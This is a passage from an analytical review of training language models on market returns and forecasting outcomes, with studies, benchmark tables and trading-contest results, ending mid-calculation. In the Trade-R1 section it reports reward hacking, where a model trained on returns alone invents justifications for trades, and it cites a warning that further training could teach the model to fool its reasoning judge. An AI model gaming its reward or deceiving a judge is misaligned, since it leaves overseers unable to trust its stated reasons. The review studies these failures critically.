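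Scoring each share against the market removes much of the common movement. If that lowers the correlation to 0.02, the 500 shares are equivalent to about 45 independent outcomes a day, and 55 days are enough. Training a model to rank shares is therefore much more promising than training it to guess the market's direction, provided the same rule works for every share. A model can still learn from noisy outcomes, and *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports gains from similar training on forecasts of real-world events.

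### Learning to be overconfident

GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes another problem when outcomes are uncertain. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the stated probability equals the true probability.

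Suppose a share has a 70% chance of rising, and the model writes two answers, one giving 70% and the other 90%:

- If the share rises, the 90% forecast scores 0.25 higher.
- If the share falls, the 70% forecast scores 1.10 higher.

The honest forecast scores higher by about 0.15 on average (0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25). But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns both gaps into advantages of +1 and −1, so the size of the gap no longer matters. The 90% forecast scores higher 70% of the time, so GRPO reinforces it.

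In a simulation with 10,000 yes-or-no questions, GRPO pushed forecasts to the lowest or highest probability available. The average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. When Bereket and Leskovec trained a language model to predict the results of real gene experiments, the gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same either way, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

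A trader who sizes bets by such forecasts could be ruined. For an even-money bet with a probability p of winning, the stake that maximizes long-run growth is a fraction 2p − 1 of the trader's money. A true probability of 52% calls for a stake of 4%, but a forecast of 99% would lead the trader to stake 98%. Developers can avoid this problem by leaving out the division or using another training method, but the noise in the outcomes is much harder to remove.

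### One history, late rewards and profit without skill

A coding model can rerun its program in a fresh copy of the same environment, but the market events of 2008 happened only once. Wang, Holzer and colleagues note in *FinRL Contests* (2025) that a simulation built from past prices may be deterministic during training, while real trading is not. An agent that sees the same months hundreds of times can raise its score by learning what happened on particular dates. More computing power only lets it go through the same history more times.

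Trading rewards also come late. If the reward is the return over the next ten days, the rewards for Monday and Tuesday share nine of their ten days, so a year of daily decisions contains only about 25 non-overlapping results. If a trade loses money on the eighth day, the reward doesn't show whether the original reasoning was bad or something unforeseeable happened after the trade was made.

Rewarding raw profit may also train a model to take risks, because in a rising market an agent that borrows money to buy more shares earns more on average without forecasting anything. In *FLAG-TRADER*, Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded an agent for the daily change in its Sharpe ratio. This helps because, borrowing costs aside, doubling every position leaves the ratio about the same. They report that a tiny language model trained this way beat buy-and-hold and much larger models in tests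 on five shares and a cryptocurrency. But a Sharpe ratio based on a few days is extremely noisy, and holding shares in a good year also produces a high one.

### Rewarding returns and checking the reasons

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested market returns as a reward in *Trade-R1*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, on daily summaries of Chinese financial news from July 2024 to June 2025. Each day the model picked shares in 15 investment styles, such as looking for high dividends or companies recovering from trouble. It wrote eight answers for each style, and GRPO compared their returns over the next ten days, measured against the CSI 300 index and after trading costs.

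Comparing returns within a group helps because a fall in the whole market hurts all eight portfolios, and subtracting the group's average removes much of that effect. It does not remove the effect of luck in how individual shares perform.

Sun and colleagues feared that the model would memorize past winners and invent reasons for buying them, so they also trained versions with a check on the reasoning. A program first found the news passages that mentioned the chosen shares. A second language model then judged whether the reasoning matched those passages, whether the decision followed from the reasoning, and whether the decision fitted the passages. The score s, between 0 and 1, was the average of the three judgements.

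One version added a fixed bonus of 2s to the return r. Another scaled the return:

- for a gain, the reward was r × (0.5 + s);
- for a loss, it was r × (2 − s).

A 4% gain therefore earned a reward of 6 with perfect reasoning and 2 with worthless reasoning, while a 4% loss earned -4 or -8 respectively. The formula had to treat gains and losses differently because, when the researchers multiplied r by s, the model could reduce the penalty for a loss by reasoning badly. Its average reasoning score was 0.71 on profitable trades and 0.58 on losing ones.

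They tested every version from July to October 2025 on Chinese shares, and on US shares that were not used in training. The reasoning scores below are for the Chinese shares.

| Model | China: return | China: Sharpe | US: return | US: Sharpe | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 32.6% | 2.79 | 16.9% | 2.18 | 0.90 |
| Trained on returns only | 37.6% | 3.03 | 12.6% | 1.71 | 0.44 |
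| With fixed bonus | 39.4% | 3.07 | 11.4% | 1.47 | 0.96 |
| With scaled returns | 37.8% | 3.04 | 15.3% | 1.95 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.8% | 2.70 | 21.3% | 2.66 | 0.58 |
| Market index | 17.9% | 3.31 | 10.4% | 2.42 | |

Training on returns alone made the model's explanations much worse. Its reasoning score halved, and the rate of invented claims rose from 2% to 23%. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, which is fair if the aim was sound analysis. But the reward measured returns, and in China the model still earned more than the untrained one. The reasoning checks repaired the explanations.

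The evidence that any of this training taught the model to trade is weaker. Every trained version did worse than the untrained model on US shares, although the version with scaled returns was only 1.6 percentage points behind, well within the variation between training runs. The US comparison tests whether the learning carries over to another country, not whether it still works as a market changes over time. In China, none of the versions matched the index's Sharpe ratio, so their higher returns came with more risk. The test also covers only about eight separate ten-day periods in a strongly rising market, and the researchers' five training runs don't add to that history.

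A check on reasoning cannot remove the noise either. It reduces the reward for a lucky trade with bad reasons, but a lucky trade with plausible reasons gets a reward 1.5 times as large. Sun and colleagues also warn that longer training might teach the model to fool the judge.

### When better predictions don't pay

A developer can avoid some of the difficulty of rewarding profit by rewarding correct predictions instead. *The Losing Winner* (Jang, Kim and Zhang, 2025) tested this with Bitcoin. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, daily prices, trading volumes and technical indicators, and asked whether the next day would be bullish, bearish or roughly flat. After fine-tuning the model on past examples, they trained it with RLVR, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and also checking the answer's format.

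The trained model predicted more accurately than the original but earned a lower return in simulated trading. In *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), the most accurate agent returned −14.8%.

Jang and colleagues attribute the result to the reward ignoring the size of price moves. Suppose a trader is right on six days when Bitcoin moves by 1%, and wrong on four days when it moves by 2%. The trader is 60% accurate but loses about 2%. Another trader who makes the opposite call every day is 40% accurate but gains about 2%. The experiment's reward would give the losing trader six points and the profitable one four.

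This failure could occur in a market that never changed, so it isn't evidence of non-stationarity. Rewarding the return instead would fix the mismatch between accuracy and profit, but it would add noise because a few very large moves would dominate the training. The result comes from one small model and one asset, so it shows that accuracy and profit can diverge but doesn't establish that they usually do.

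*When Valid Signals Fail* (Yang, 2026) tests a changing market more directly. A large language model with fixed weights read each day's news and company filings and scored each share on how positive, important, contradictory and new the news was. A much smaller neural network then learned to trade shares in 20 large US companies and an S&P 500 fund by reinforcement learning on data from 2023 and 2024. Yang tested it on the first half of 2025, when US tariffs shook the market, and on the calmer second half. The table shows average Sharpe ratios over five training runs with different random seeds.

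| Inputs | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Prices and news scores | −0.41 | 1.00 |
| Prices and economic data | −0.01 | 1.10 |
| All three | −0.27 | 1.04 |

Yang concludes that the news scores were predictive but became noise when the market regime changed. The pattern fits this explanation, but two problems make it doubtful.

The differences could easily be luck. None of the additional inputs made a statistically significant difference in the first half, and the gain from using all three wasn't significant in the second. The random seed mattered more than the inputs. With one seed, the price-only agent had a Sharpe ratio of 1.16 in the first half, although the average over all five seeds was almost zero. In the second half, holding the S&P 500 fund had a Sharpe ratio of 1.76, better than any of the agents' averages.

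The signals were also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The abstract reports a correlation above 0.15 between the ranking of shares by score and the ranking by later return, but the average correlations in the results are between 0.01 and 0.04. The larger figures in the results are averages divided by the standard deviation of the daily correlations. Yang chose the language model's instructions because they worked best in January 2025, and this ratio fell from 0.10 that month to −0.04 in February. Perhaps the scores stopped working when the regime changed, but they may never have been good enough to help.

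### Results that favour special training

In *Trading-R1*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable result for reinforcement learning. They trained a small Qwen model on 100,000 examples covering 14 large US shares and funds between January 2024 and May 2025. Each of the three training stages combined examples to imitate with reinforcement learning. The model learned first to organize an investment report, then to support its claims with quotations, and finally to choose among strong buy, buy, hold, sell and strong sell.

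The researchers used later prices to determine the correct choice. They calculated returns over the next 3, 7 and 15 days, divided them by recent volatility and combined them with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. They labelled the top 15% of results "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", and the bottom 3% "strong sell". Dividing by volatility is a sensible response to the noise because it stops a few turbulent weeks from dominating the rewards.

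In a test on six assets from June to August 2024, Trading-R1 returned 5.0% on average. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned 3.2%, and an untrained Qwen model of the same size lost 1.1%. Versions trained with only imitation or only reinforcement learning returned 1.8% and 1.5%, so combining the two seems to have helped.

This is weaker evidence than it appears:

- Xiao and colleagues left the test months out of the training data but included the nine months that followed. The model could have learned from later news which companies did well. The correct choices for late May 2024 also depended on prices in June, inside the test period.
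- The results include no buy-and-hold comparison. The S&P 500 rose about 7% in those three months, while Trading-R1 made 3.3% trading a fund that tracks it. Apple rose about 19%, and Trading-R1 made 5.8% on it. The model may have taken less risk, but it evidently missed much of the rise.
- Three months and six assets that tend to move together provide very few independent results. The text and the results table even disagree about the Sharpe ratio for Nvidia, giving 1.88 and 2.72.

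In the same study, three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini and a DeepSeek model, all lost money on average, while the general-purpose GPT-4.1 made a profit. Xiao and colleagues suggest that training focused on mathematics and code made the reasoning models less suited to ambiguous financial data. This is possible, but the models also differ in size and in how reliably they follow instructions, and the test is too short to separate these causes.

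An improvement after training doesn't prove that the reward taught the model anything about markets. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) found that RLVR could raise Qwen models' mathematics scores even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. Trade-R1, *The Losing Winner* and Trading-R1 all used Qwen models. A useful control would be to train a second copy of the model with the market outcomes shuffled between dates. If it traded as well as the first, the first copy's gains would have come from something other than the information in those outcomes.

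In *Learning to Trade Like an Expert*, Pan and Liew (2026) avoided market rewards by training a model on questions with an answer key, much like those available in mathematics. They used GPT-4o to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from trading textbooks and 400 from market data between 2010 and 2025. Three other language models checked the answers, and human experts settled the cases where all three disagreed. Pan and Liew then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on worked answers to 980 of the questions.

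The model's accuracy on unseen questions rose from 58% to 82%, close to that of frontier models. Pan and Liew then had it trade in 150 episodes of 25 days, split equally between rising, falling and mixed markets. These are the average returns per episode:

| Model | Rising | Falling | Mixed | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | +24.6% | −4.9% | −1.0% | +6.2% |
| Fine-tuned Llama | +43.7% | −21.7% | +0.9% | +7.6% |
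| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +21.3% | +14.6% | +0.3% | +12.0% |

The overall improvement is small and comes from larger bets on rising prices. Fine-tuning added 19 percentage points in rising markets and subtracted 17 in falling ones. The average therefore depends on the mix of episodes, which the researchers selected based on later price movements. With somewhat more falling markets, the fine-tuned model would have done worse than the original. The simulation also left out trading costs, which would have hurt the original model more because it traded over three times as much.

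DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest accuracy on the questions, 87%, but lost 14% in falling markets. Questions with a fixed answer key can teach a model what textbooks recommend, but not when that advice has stopped working. Claude made gains in both rising and falling markets, which could reflect either real skill or prior exposure to the historical prices used, since its training text may have covered them.

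## Where training on real-world outcomes has worked

The daily direction of a share price is close to the worst case for learning from outcomes. Developers have had much more success training language models to forecast elections, appointments and policy decisions, and the best AI forecasters now roughly match the best human ones. Politics and world events also change constantly, so change alone is not enough to make standard training fail.

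### Training on questions about the recent past

A developer can train a forecasting model on past events that happened after its training cutoff, because its training data doesn't include their outcomes. The developer can ask the model to predict one of these events, supply only news from before it happened, and score the answer immediately.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, used this method to train OpenForecaster, a version of the small open model Qwen3-8B. Earlier projects took their questions from prediction markets, where most questions have yes-or-no answers. A model that reasons badly still gets such a question right about half the time, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning. Chandak and colleagues mainly used questions with short open answers, which a model seldom gets right by luck. One example is who would become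 Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date.

They created the questions automatically:

1. A language model wrote up to three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025.
2. A second model rejected questions that the article did not clearly answer and kept the best remaining one from each article.
3. The second model rewrote questions that gave away the answer, and a program deleted any that still contained it.
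4. After further filtering, 52,183 of about 745,000 questions remained.

The third step mattered greatly because over 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer. A model trained on unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting.

For each question, the model received up to five news passages published at least a month before the answer became known. It gave an answer and a probability q that the answer was right. The reward was

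- 1 + [1 − (1 − q)²] for a right answer;
- −q² for a wrong one.

Without the first 1, this is a form of the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. Its average is highest, at p², when q equals p, the true chance that the answer is right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns at most 0.01 on average. When Chandak and colleagues used the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. The extra point for a right answer raises the average reward for a 10% guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so the model still has no reason to overstate its confidence.

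The researchers tested OpenForecaster on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets that had not supplied its training questions. Its Brier score was better than that of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model about 15 times as large, although some larger models answered more questions correctly. The same training raised the accuracy of another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, by 25 percentage points, and that model's scores kept improving as the researchers added training questions.

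Training on the questions in date order worked about as well as training on them in random order. If the relation between news and outcomes had changed quickly, finishing with the most recent questions should have helped. This minor result suggests that the relation mostly held even though the events were new every month, presumably because the skills of weighing evidence and judging how often similar events happen stayed useful.

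Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went further in *AlphaBet* by training a model to find its own evidence. They trained it on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, with forecasts dated from August 2025 to February 2026. The model searched an archive of news available on each date and made about four forecasts per event as new information arrived. They then tested it on 230 events from March to May 2026.

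Their Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all possible outcomes, so lower is better. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows the probability a forecaster typically gave the actual outcome, as a share of the probability the crowd gave it.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score | Relative to crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 22.9% | 0.771 | 48% |
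| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 48% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, OpenForecaster's method | 42.8% | 0.765 | 43% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, AlphaBet with one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 60% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, AlphaBet with several dates | 50.5% | 0.626 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0% | 0.624 | 69% |

Training on about a thousand events greatly improved forecasts, and the improvement lasted into the following three months. Unrelated events provide more independent training examples than shares that rise and fall together, and the available evidence often clearly favors one outcome. However, every forecaster in the test did worse than the crowd.

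OpenForecaster's method did poorly here, although it improved the same model's Brier score on a second benchmark. Ye and colleagues suggest that training on ready-made news passages made the model less likely to search. The model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 before training. The margins of error overlap, so the poor result is weak evidence against the method.

A third project reports similar gains, but its test is less convincing. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting startup Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models in the comparison. However, the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025 and the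 test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, so the model could have learned from later events how some of the test questions turned out.

All three projects left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which made forecasts overconfident in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. Ye and colleagues tested this choice and found that the division made the probabilities worse but hardly affected accuracy.

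### AI against the best human forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal Cup, in which people and AI systems forecast about fifty events. In September, the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI system had won the Cup for the first time.

Luck matters a lot in a contest of this size. The AI that came third in the spring was in 40th place partway through the summer. In August, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places, which is more persuasive than one system's rank. De Neufville, who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

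Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot.

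These results are better evidence about general models than about training on outcomes. Mantic wrote in March 2026 that the most successful systems so far had combined an ordinary frontier model with a program that gathers information, and that, to its knowledge, nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models are only about six months behind the specialized systems. A model with fixed weights can evidently forecast a changing world quite well when its input includes fresh information.

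### Accurate forecasts and profitable trades

A forecaster is scored against what happens, but a trader's profit also depends on the price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, the event has a 70% chance, and each purchase costs a fee of 2 cents:

- A forecaster who says 75% is only five points off. If the market price is 70 cents, the forecaster buys, expecting to gain 3 cents, and loses 2 cents on average.
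- A forecaster who says 80% is ten points off. If the market price is 60 cents, this forecaster buys and gains 8 cents on average.

The second forecaster is less accurate but makes money because the price is wrong by more than the fee and the forecast correctly shows whether the price is too high or too low. To profit consistently, a trader needs information that the price doesn't already reflect.

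Results from ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, show how hard this is. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. Half the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and many participants see the market price from ten days before their forecast is due.

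*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether any forecaster on ForecastBench improved on the market price. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 when they weren't given the price, barely better than the 50 earned by answering 50% every time. When given the price, they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by repeating it. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. None was significantly more accurate after correction for the number of tests, though an AI system called Cassi and the median superforecaster came closest.

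The comparison is a little unfair to the forecaster, because the price on the due date was newer than the one in the prompt, but it is the right one for a trader, who has to buy at today's price. About half of the questions also had prices within five points of 0 or 100%, which left little room for improvement. A forecaster who does worse than the market on average might still make money by skipping those questions and betting only where the price seems badly wrong.

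In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one startup founder claims that an AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Another claims to have beaten the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed to be unaffected by general market moves. Neither claim comes with audited accounts. The first founder doesn't expect to repeat the result, because the AI has already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems now compete for the rest. If the story is true, the AI had a real edge in a small market and competition is removing it.

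Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises another problem for AI systems that rely heavily on market data. Their forecasts move with the market, so when traders overreact to news, the forecasts do too. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this argument, but a trader who copies the market can't profit from its mistakes.

### Trading firms that train on market data

Trading firms have made the best-resourced attempts to train large models for trading, using market data instead of text. These models learn from sequences of orders, cancellations and trades much as a language model learns from sequences of words. A review article by the business school Chicago Booth describes the work of Hudson River Trading, which handles roughly 10% of US share trading. Marc Khoury, a researcher at the firm, said in 2025 that it trained on more than two decades and 100 terabytes of data,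 comparable in size to the training data for a frontier language model. He also said that predictions improved as the firm added data.

Jane Street, another trading firm, bought $6 billion of computing capacity from the cloud company CoreWeave. Ron Minsky, Jane Street's co-head of technology, said the firm's models estimate what an asset is worth, according to Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*. XTX Markets has announced a data centre in Finland costing more than $1 billion, which indicates that its plans are large but doesn't show what its models can do. Optiver's intern exam, mentioned earlier, tested general models, not models trained on Optiver's data.

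Short horizons help these firms because many more observations arrive before the market changes. Suppose a signal predicts the direction of the next price move correctly 51% of the time, and rises and falls are equally large. The average reward per call is then 0.02, half that in the earlier 52% example, so confirming the signal takes four times as many independent calls, or 10,000:

- A trader who makes one call a day needs about 40 years.
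- A trader who makes one call a minute needs 26 trading days, since US exchanges are open for 390 minutes a day.

If the pattern lasts for six months, the first trader gets 126 observations and the second about 49,000. The second trader can also notice within weeks that the pattern has disappeared. Real one-minute returns are not fully independent, but the second trader still has far more information.

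The gain per trade is tiny, however. A share with a daily volatility of 1% typically moves about 0.04% in a minute, so the signal is worth about 0.0008% per trade, or 8 cents on $10,000. At the 0.1% fee in the FinRL Contest, buying and selling would cost $20. Only a trader with extremely low costs could use such a signal. Market makers, which continuously offer to buy and sell, have an advantage because they can earn the gap between the buying and selling prices instead of paying it. They can use a weak signal to adjust their offers without making a separate trade.

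The models have to be fast, which limits their size. Minsky said that some of Jane Street's strategies must respond in under 100 nanoseconds, far too fast for a large model. Khoury said that large models are good at predicting prices one minute ahead, but take too long for the firm to profit from the predictions. Larger models predict better but run more slowly, so firms have to look for a model size and prediction horizon at which the prediction is still useful when it arrives.

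Academic studies support parts of this account. Chicago Booth describes LOBERT, a model trained on 470 million order messages for four large US shares from May to September 2015. That is roughly a million messages per share per day, compared with one observation a month in the dispute over very large models. LOBERT predicted the type of the next message correctly 28% of the time, compared with 6% for earlier models, though a correct prediction does not guarantee a profit. The next message is far more predictable than tomorrow's return because trading programs react to each other's orders in regular ways.

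At longer horizons the results are more mixed. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang trained large models on 2 billion daily returns from 94 countries. These models did much better than general forecasting models, which supports training on financial data. In the main comparison, the best of them returned about 37% a year, while an older method based on decision trees returned about 47%. More data and tuning improved the large models further.

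The firms' evidence is testimony from people who also want to recruit researchers, and it doesn't include the models' returns. Jane Street reported $10.3 billion of profit in the first quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg put Hudson River Trading's 2025 trading revenue at an estimated $12.3 billion. These totals also reflect speed, low costs, capital and many other strategies. The firms' spending on computers is better evidence than their talks because they lose money if the models don't help, but they could still be wrong about whether the models do.

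Models with short horizons are also vulnerable to change. The switch in US stock prices from sixteenths of a dollar to cents in 2001 would have altered many patterns in order data overnight. A firm can retrain on the new data within weeks, but it must stay in business until then.

### Language models as research assistants

Skill in coding and mathematics can help with trading even if a language model never chooses a trade. A quant, someone who uses mathematics and data to invest, might ask a model to clean a dataset, program a trading idea, run a backtest and check the calculation for errors. These tasks resemble the ones frontier models learned through RLVR. The quant can test right away whether the program calculates the requested signal. In *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants*, Mannix (2026) credits progress in mathematics with making models plausible research assistants.

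Practitioners value this help but say it does not extend to finding new edges. Chris Taylor, a partner at a London trading firm, told Hedgeweek in November 2026 that AI tools are most useful for exploring and programming experienced researchers' ideas (*No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*). He said the tools are bad at generating ideas because their training text contains an enormous amount of bad research on finding an edge and little or no good research. This is plausible, since firms have good reason not to publish their best work, but it is one trader's judgement rather than a measurement.

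Taylor also warned that signals developed with AI often improve a backtest far more than live trading, even when researchers take the usual precautions. Faster research makes this problem worse. Suppose a team tests ideas that have no edge and accepts any with a t-statistic above 2. If it tests 20, it will accept one about every other time. If a language model lets it test 1,000, it will accept about 23. To keep the chance of any false discovery among 1,000 ideas below 5%, the team would need to require a t-statistic of about 3.9. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs 15 years of data to reach that, compared with four years for a t-statistic of 2, and AI does not make new market data arrive faster.

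The indirect route can still help a firm cope with change. If a signal fades, a team that can program and check a replacement in a day instead of a month loses less income. Rivals can buy the same language models, though, so the advantage may go to firms with something the models can't supply. Amadeo Alentorn of Jupiter Asset Management told Hedgeweek that his team has collected data live for 20 years, including records of its own trading costs that nobody can buy. Because the data was collected live, the team knows exactly what information it had on any past day, which protects its backtests from one kind of look-ahead bias.

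### What the public record leaves out

*When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* argues that the public record makes AI trading look worse than it is. Outsiders run most of the public bots, and the article finds their results indistinguishable from chance. A fund with a working system would keep quiet, because publicity attracts competitors and trading profits are worth more than online followers.

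The incentive is real and could substantially distort the public record. Suppose 100 teams build trading systems and ten succeed. If half of the failures and one in ten of the successes become public, people will see 45 failures and one success, a success rate of about 2% when the true rate is 10%.

On the other hand, startups advertise their successes to attract customers and investors, and researchers find it easier to publish a strategy that beat the market than one that didn't. The founders who told of huge profits on Kalshi and in shares were at a conference on prediction markets, where people whose bots lost money had less reason to talk. The record therefore contains too many impressive backtests and too few working systems.

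Secrecy also can't explain away the results of contests that publish every entrant's performance, such as Alpha Arena. Those results are fair evidence about the general models that took part, though they reveal little about private systems with better data and lower costs. Firms would likely stay silent about their private systems whether or not they worked. The secrecy argument is therefore a good reason not to conclude from public failures that AI trading is impossible, but it isn't evidence that any particular firm has succeeded.

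## How frontier models have performed in trading contests

Most frontier models have lost money in public trading contests, although a few have made large gains. The contests usually last only a few weeks, and many involve heavy leverage or ignore trading costs, so they are weak evidence of how well models perform in a changing market.

### Alpha Arena

Nof1 ran the first season from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Six models each had $10,000 to trade six cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin. They used perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price, never expire and allow leveraged bets on a rise or fall. Sina reports a leverage limit of 20 times.

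All the models received the same prompt, which contained recent prices, trading volumes, technical indicators and the state of the model's account. The goal was to maximize profit. For each trade, a model had to give the direction, size and leverage, its confidence from 0 to 1, and a plan for when to sell. After opening a position, it could not add to it or reduce it.

ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025) and Sina agree on the winners but not on the losers. ForkLog gives the balances that Nof1's founder posted, and Sina gives percentage returns.

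| Model | Final balance (founder) | Return (Sina) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −56.7% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −45.3% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −62.7% |

By either count, the six accounts together lost between 28% and 30%. Bitcoin ended the contest close to its starting price.

The next round, Season 1.5, began on 20 November 2025 and lasted two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares, such as Nvidia and Tesla, and the Nasdaq-100 index. Each model had $10,000 in each of four contests, which differed in their rules:

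- a baseline with no extra conditions;
- a defensive contest with strict limits on losses;
- a contest in which models could see their rivals' balances and rankings;
- a contest with high leverage.

In the second season, eight models each entered four contests, and six of the 32 results were profitable. The accounts together lost about a third of their capital. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% in the contest that showed rivals' results and 12.1% across all four, which implies an average of about 4.6% in the other three. SUI Group attributes the 32 results to both seasons, but the second season alone accounts for all of them. Including Season 1, eight of 38 results were profitable.

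Season 2 has not yet taken place, so the most recent live results are from HKU Business School's six-week contest, which began in April 2026. Ten models each had $100,000 to trade currencies, precious metals and a US share index. Returns ranged from +9.9% for Qwen3.5 Plus to −15.1% for DeepSeek V3.2, and GPT-5.4 roughly broke even. For models released since mid-2026, the best evidence is Wang's study, which included Claude Haiku 5.5 and found no significant alpha in any run.

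### Four research benchmarks

University researchers have built similar tests with more models and markets. *StockBench* (Chen and colleagues) replays recent share prices day by day. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) and *AI-TRADER* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) test models on live prices. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent Market Arena, which varies both the model and the program around it.

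| Benchmark | Market | Period | Live or replayed | Baseline | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StockBench | 20 large US shares | March–June 2025 | Replayed | Buy and hold, equal amounts | 8 of 13 models beat the baseline, before costs |
| LiveTradeBench | 15 US shares; 10 Polymarket contracts | August–October 2025 | Live | None | All 21 models gained on shares; 17 lost on Polymarket |
| AI-Trader | US and Chinese shares; cryptocurrencies | Late 2025 | Live | Market indexes | Most of the six models had poor returns and weak risk control |
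| Agent Market Arena | Shares and cryptocurrencies | 2025 | Live | A simple single-agent design | The agent framework mattered more than the model |

Chen and colleagues conclude that most models struggle to beat buying and holding, but their results are more favourable. Buying and holding returned 0.4%, and eight models did better, led by a Qwen3 model with 2.5%. These leads are too small to mean much. Kimi K2 beat buying and holding by 1.5 percentage points, but its returns in three runs on the same data had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The simulation also charged no trading costs.

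LiveTradeBench also left out costs, and its lack of a baseline makes the stock results look better than they were. The models gained between 1.8% and 6.3% on stocks, but the S&P 500 rose about 5% over the same weeks, and only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 clearly beat that. Results on Polymarket varied far more, from +20.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to −57.6% for a Qwen3 reasoning model.

### General ability and trading results

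General benchmark scores have predicted trading results poorly. Yu and colleagues compared returns with scores on LMArena, which ranks models by people's preferences between their answers. The rank correlation was 0.05 for shares and −0.38 for Polymarket. Models built for extended reasoning had no clear advantage in LiveTradeBench or StockBench. HKU Business School's trading results also did not match its earlier rankings of models' reasoning.

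These findings don't show that general ability is useless for trading, because noisy returns can hide a real relation. If luck explains a share L of the differences in returns between models, the correlation between ability and returns is on average

observed correlation = true correlation × √(1 − L).

With L at 90%, even a perfect relation between ability and lasting trading skill would appear as a correlation of only about 0.32. With 21 models, a correlation must be above about 0.43 to be statistically significant, so the study would usually be unable to detect such a relation. The Polymarket correlation of −0.38 isn't significant either.

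Ability may be easier to see in tasks with many separate outcomes. Intelligent Alpha, an investment firm, tests how well ten models predict company earnings. According to ThinkAdvisor, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the fourth quarter of 2025, and the firm's head said that models tend to improve with every release. The 68% is hard to judge without knowing how often a simple guess would be right. Predicting earnings is also easier than predicting how the share price will react.

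In Agent Market Arena, Qian and colleagues combined four frameworks with five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. A framework is the program that determines what data the model sees, what it remembers and how it divides the work. Changing the framework altered the results more than changing the model did.

This is partly a result of the design, because some of the frameworks were deliberately built to take different levels of risk. It still means that a model's loss in one contest may be due to the software around it. In early tests for Alpha Arena, Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest and labelled them clearly, but several models read them in the opposite order. This makes a fall look like a rise, which would lead to bad trades in any market. Reversing the list fixed the error without any new training, which supports Nof1's claim about infrastructure more than its claim about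 training.

### How much one contest can prove

A rough calculation for Alpha Arena's first season shows how uncertain the rankings are. Suppose a model's positions are worth three times its capital, and the coins have a daily volatility of 3%. The account then has a daily volatility of 9%, and over 17 days the standard deviation of its return is about

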